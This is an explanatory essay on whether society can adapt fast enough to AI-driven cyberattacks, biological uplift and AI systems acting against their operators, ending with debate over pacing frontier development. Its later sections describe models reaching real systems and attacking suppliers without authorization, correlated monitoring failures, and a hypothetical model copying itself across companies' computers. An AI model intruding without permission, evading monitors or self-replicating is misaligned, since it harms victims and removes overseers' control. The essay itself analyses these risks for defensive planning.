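The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The network had automatic security controls but no security team watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI also turned off the safeguards that limit hacking help in the public version. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real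 users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 percent. Still, AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models may be able to do more than the test required.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long human experts take to do them. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which soon proved too slow as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could handle 16-minute tasks with 80 percent reliability. At one doubling every 4.7 months, models would have needed more than two years to reach 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. Within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks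 every time. Six tasks are a small sample, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its time, so the true acceleration is uncertain. The security company Irregular also found a large jump, reporting in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Attacks on real organizations have increased too, but they have been less inventive. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of patches but no comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap downloadable models, and that none of the weaknesses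 they exploited were new. So organizations that patch promptly and control access well should still be able to stop many of these attacks. That may change in 2027. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and downloadable models will match it between February and June if they stay three to seven months behind.

### Theft and disruption

Companies can usually recover from having money stolen or files encrypted, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. How long a country could tolerate a rise in such attacks depends on how fast the losses grow. Losses would double about every 13 months if they grew as fast as Google's monthly count of exploited flaws did between 2025 and 2026, and every 4.7 months if they grew as fast as hacking ability in AISI's February estimate.

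Suppose computer crime costs a country 1 percent of its income and the country could bear 10 percent for a time. Both figures are guesses. Losses would reach the limit after 16 months at the faster rate and 43 months at the slower one. Most organizations can install a patch well within that time, and many can replace old equipment. But a small clinic may close after a single attack, even if the country's losses are far below its limit.

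### When everything fails at once

Those losses are bearable partly because they hit different organizations at different times. A damaged company can borrow money, hire specialists and buy from suppliers that are still working. If electricity, phones and payments failed together, much of this help would be unavailable.

A short failure is survivable. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, though not because of an attack, and had nearly all of it back by the next morning. Most of the equipment was intact in both cases. Recovery could take much longer if an attack destroyed large transformers, which are built to order and can take two years or more to replace.

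Simultaneous attacks also leave too few people to make repairs. Suppose a country has 50 regions and five specialist crews, and a crew needs three days to restore power to one region. If five regions fail, everyone has power again after three days. If all 50 fail, the last ones wait 30 days. A hospital with four days of generator fuel could get through a three-day outage, but in a 30-day outage it would need fuel deliveries, which depend on working pumps, phones and roads.

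A shortage of skilled attackers has made it hard to hit many targets at once, but at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 50 attacks like the one on Zero Energy would total only $8,400. Shutting down a grid could cost far more, because Zero Energy represents a research company's office network, not a power station's controls. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, but attacks on some of it are much more likely than a failure of all of it.

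### Can AI help a novice make a pathogen?

Growing a virus takes practical skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI makes up for a lack of skill, using a randomized trial in a real laboratory. 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

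Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is not a significant difference. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but this difference could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

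The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Many participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

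Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and by late 2026 those results are poor evidence about the best models.

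### What if the ability spreads faster than the defense?

Suppose a company finds that its new model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and a downloadable model matches it six months later. Defenders could not use those six months to make a vaccine, because they would not know which pathogen to prepare for. Work on the vaccine would start after the attack, however long the head start, and would at best take the 100 days that the 100 Days Mission aims for.

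Masks and air filters could be ready before an attack, but installing filters in most buildings would probably take years. To have them in time, governments would need to start before anyone had shown that an AI model could help attackers, and pay for protection against a danger that might never come.

How long people could wait for a vaccine depends mainly on how much they can slow the spread of the disease. Suppose an attack infects 1,000 people and society can cope until 1 percent of the world's population, or 80 million people, has been infected, though this limit is a guess. Infections would reach that limit after about 16 doublings.

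| When the countermeasure arrives | Shortest doubling time that keeps infections under the limit |
|---|---|
| 100 days (a tested candidate exists) | 6 days |
| 230 days (unfamiliar pathogen) | 14 days |
| 697 days (when 56 percent of people had received a COVID-19 dose) | 43 days |

The 16 doublings would take seven weeks with a three-day doubling time, like Europe's in March 2020, and more than five months with a ten-day one, like that of Norway's 2009 influenza wave. A limit ten times as high would add only three or four doublings.

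The calculation applies only to diseases that spread between people. Anthrax does not spread this way, so an attack with it harms only the people directly exposed, and antibiotics can save many of them if doctors recognize the disease early.

### When the attacker is part of the defense

The historical cases are least useful for AI systems that act against their operators. Most of the historical attackers gave defenders at least days to respond, and the defenders did not depend on the attackers for their own work. An AI system can act before a person has read the first alert, and companies already rely on such systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, because they delegate more of it to AI. Code volume is a crude measure of that reliance, but if Anthropic had to switch off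 its models in an emergency, it would respond with much less help than it is used to.

Relying on one kind of model also weakens monitoring. If two independent monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, only 1 percent get past both. Two copies of the same model may well miss the same 10 percent, so the second copy would add little.

The survivable lag could be very short. If a model could copy itself onto other companies' computers and the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become about a million in 20 hours. Nobody knows whether this is possible, and there are reasons to expect slower growth. Large models need expensive chips, whose owners might notice the unexpected use, and people still run the factories and power stations those chips depend on. But if growth this fast were possible, operators who needed a day to notice it would be too late, and only a defense already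 in place, such as an automatic shutdown, could help.

People could also lose control over many years without any AI system planning it. Bernardi and colleagues describe how institutions might hand over decisions because AI seems cheaper or better, then need other AI systems to check the results because people can no longer follow them. Defenders would have plenty of time, but no attack would prompt them to start responding. The reserve would also shrink as they waited, because people who stop making decisions lose the ability to make them well.

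One reply is that capable AI can also defend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Models can work around the clock and react as fast as the attacker, which no human team can do. But this requires that the defending model not share the attacker's faults and that people let it act without their approval. Many organizations would be right to hesitate, because an attacker loses little if its AI makes a mistake, while a defending AI that wrongly isolates a hospital's computers can cause the disruption the attacker wanted. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

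Early failures may also give people time to prepare. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Developers have taken some notice. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that several of them backed a call to slow down that month.

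The faster models' abilities grow, the less time a warning gives. Suppose models start to misbehave visibly when they can handle one-hour tasks and become dangerous when they can handle 100-hour tasks. That is between six and seven doublings, which would take 31 months at AISI's February rate but 13 if the doubling time were two months. A system capable enough to wait for a better opportunity, as the attackers in Axelrod's model do, might give no warning at all.

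### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues group ways of adapting to AI by when they interrupt the harm. People can avoid a harmful use by making it difficult or risky, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage afterwards. For example, if criminals use AI to write emails that trick people into revealing their passwords, enforcing fraud laws discourages them from sending the emails, spam filters block the emails, and compensation helps the victims.

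| Attack | Avoid | Defend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | International cooperation to catch attackers | AI tools that find and patch flaws | Backup power, practice in restarting the grid |
| Engineered pathogen | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Masks, clean air, vaccines | Spare hospital capacity, treatments |
| AI acting against its operators | Limits on automating important decisions | Human approval, audits, protection for whistleblowers | Removing the AI from positions of power |

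The examples for infrastructure and AI systems come from Bernardi and colleagues, who did not include a biological attack. Avoidance makes attacks less frequent, defense shortens the lag or slows the harm, and remedies add to the reserve.

Car accidents show that adaptation can work. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that road deaths rose with the number of cars until around 1970, then fell while the number of cars kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and less tolerance for drunk driving all helped. But cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall. Society could survive this delay because each crash killed only a few people.

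To adapt to AI, people must identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked, then start again. If one round takes two years and the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, models will be able to complete tasks more than 30 times as long by the end of the round. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) argues that exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less coordination than building a comprehensive defense. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage may be permanent if a harmful process goes unchecked even briefly, and remedies are of little use in such cases.

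### Would a slower pace give defenders enough time?

Companies can give defenders more time by releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants to slow development. In November 2026 he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. The law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

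The wait would help most against AI systems that act against their operators, because people could examine a model before it influenced its successor. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from November 10 to 13, so even 60 days would be a large improvement. But AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, so testers could run their existing tests during the wait but often couldn't build a harder one.

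The effect on criminals is less clear. They have to wait for a downloadable model, and the law would not delay one made in a country without such a law. Suppose the leading companies produce a new generation every six months and their followers are six months behind. If only the leaders add a 90-day wait to each generation, the followers could catch up after two generations, leaving defenders with no head start. In practice, followers learn a lot from the leaders, so they would probably slow down too. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its limits on chip exports. He opposes a general pause, arguing that it is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

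Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop. Häggström supposes that once AI begins to improve itself, six more generations of Claude would reach the level he fears. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step", and the proposed law would gain considerably more time, though still less than many defenses take to build.

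Others object to who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September by questioning whether the industry should regulate itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. A commercial motive is a good reason to have somebody else enforce the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

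Extra time also helps little when defenders work slowly. In another 60 to 90 days, open-source maintainers working at their 2026 pace would patch 160 to 300 more of the roughly 4,450 flaws in Anthropic's backlog.
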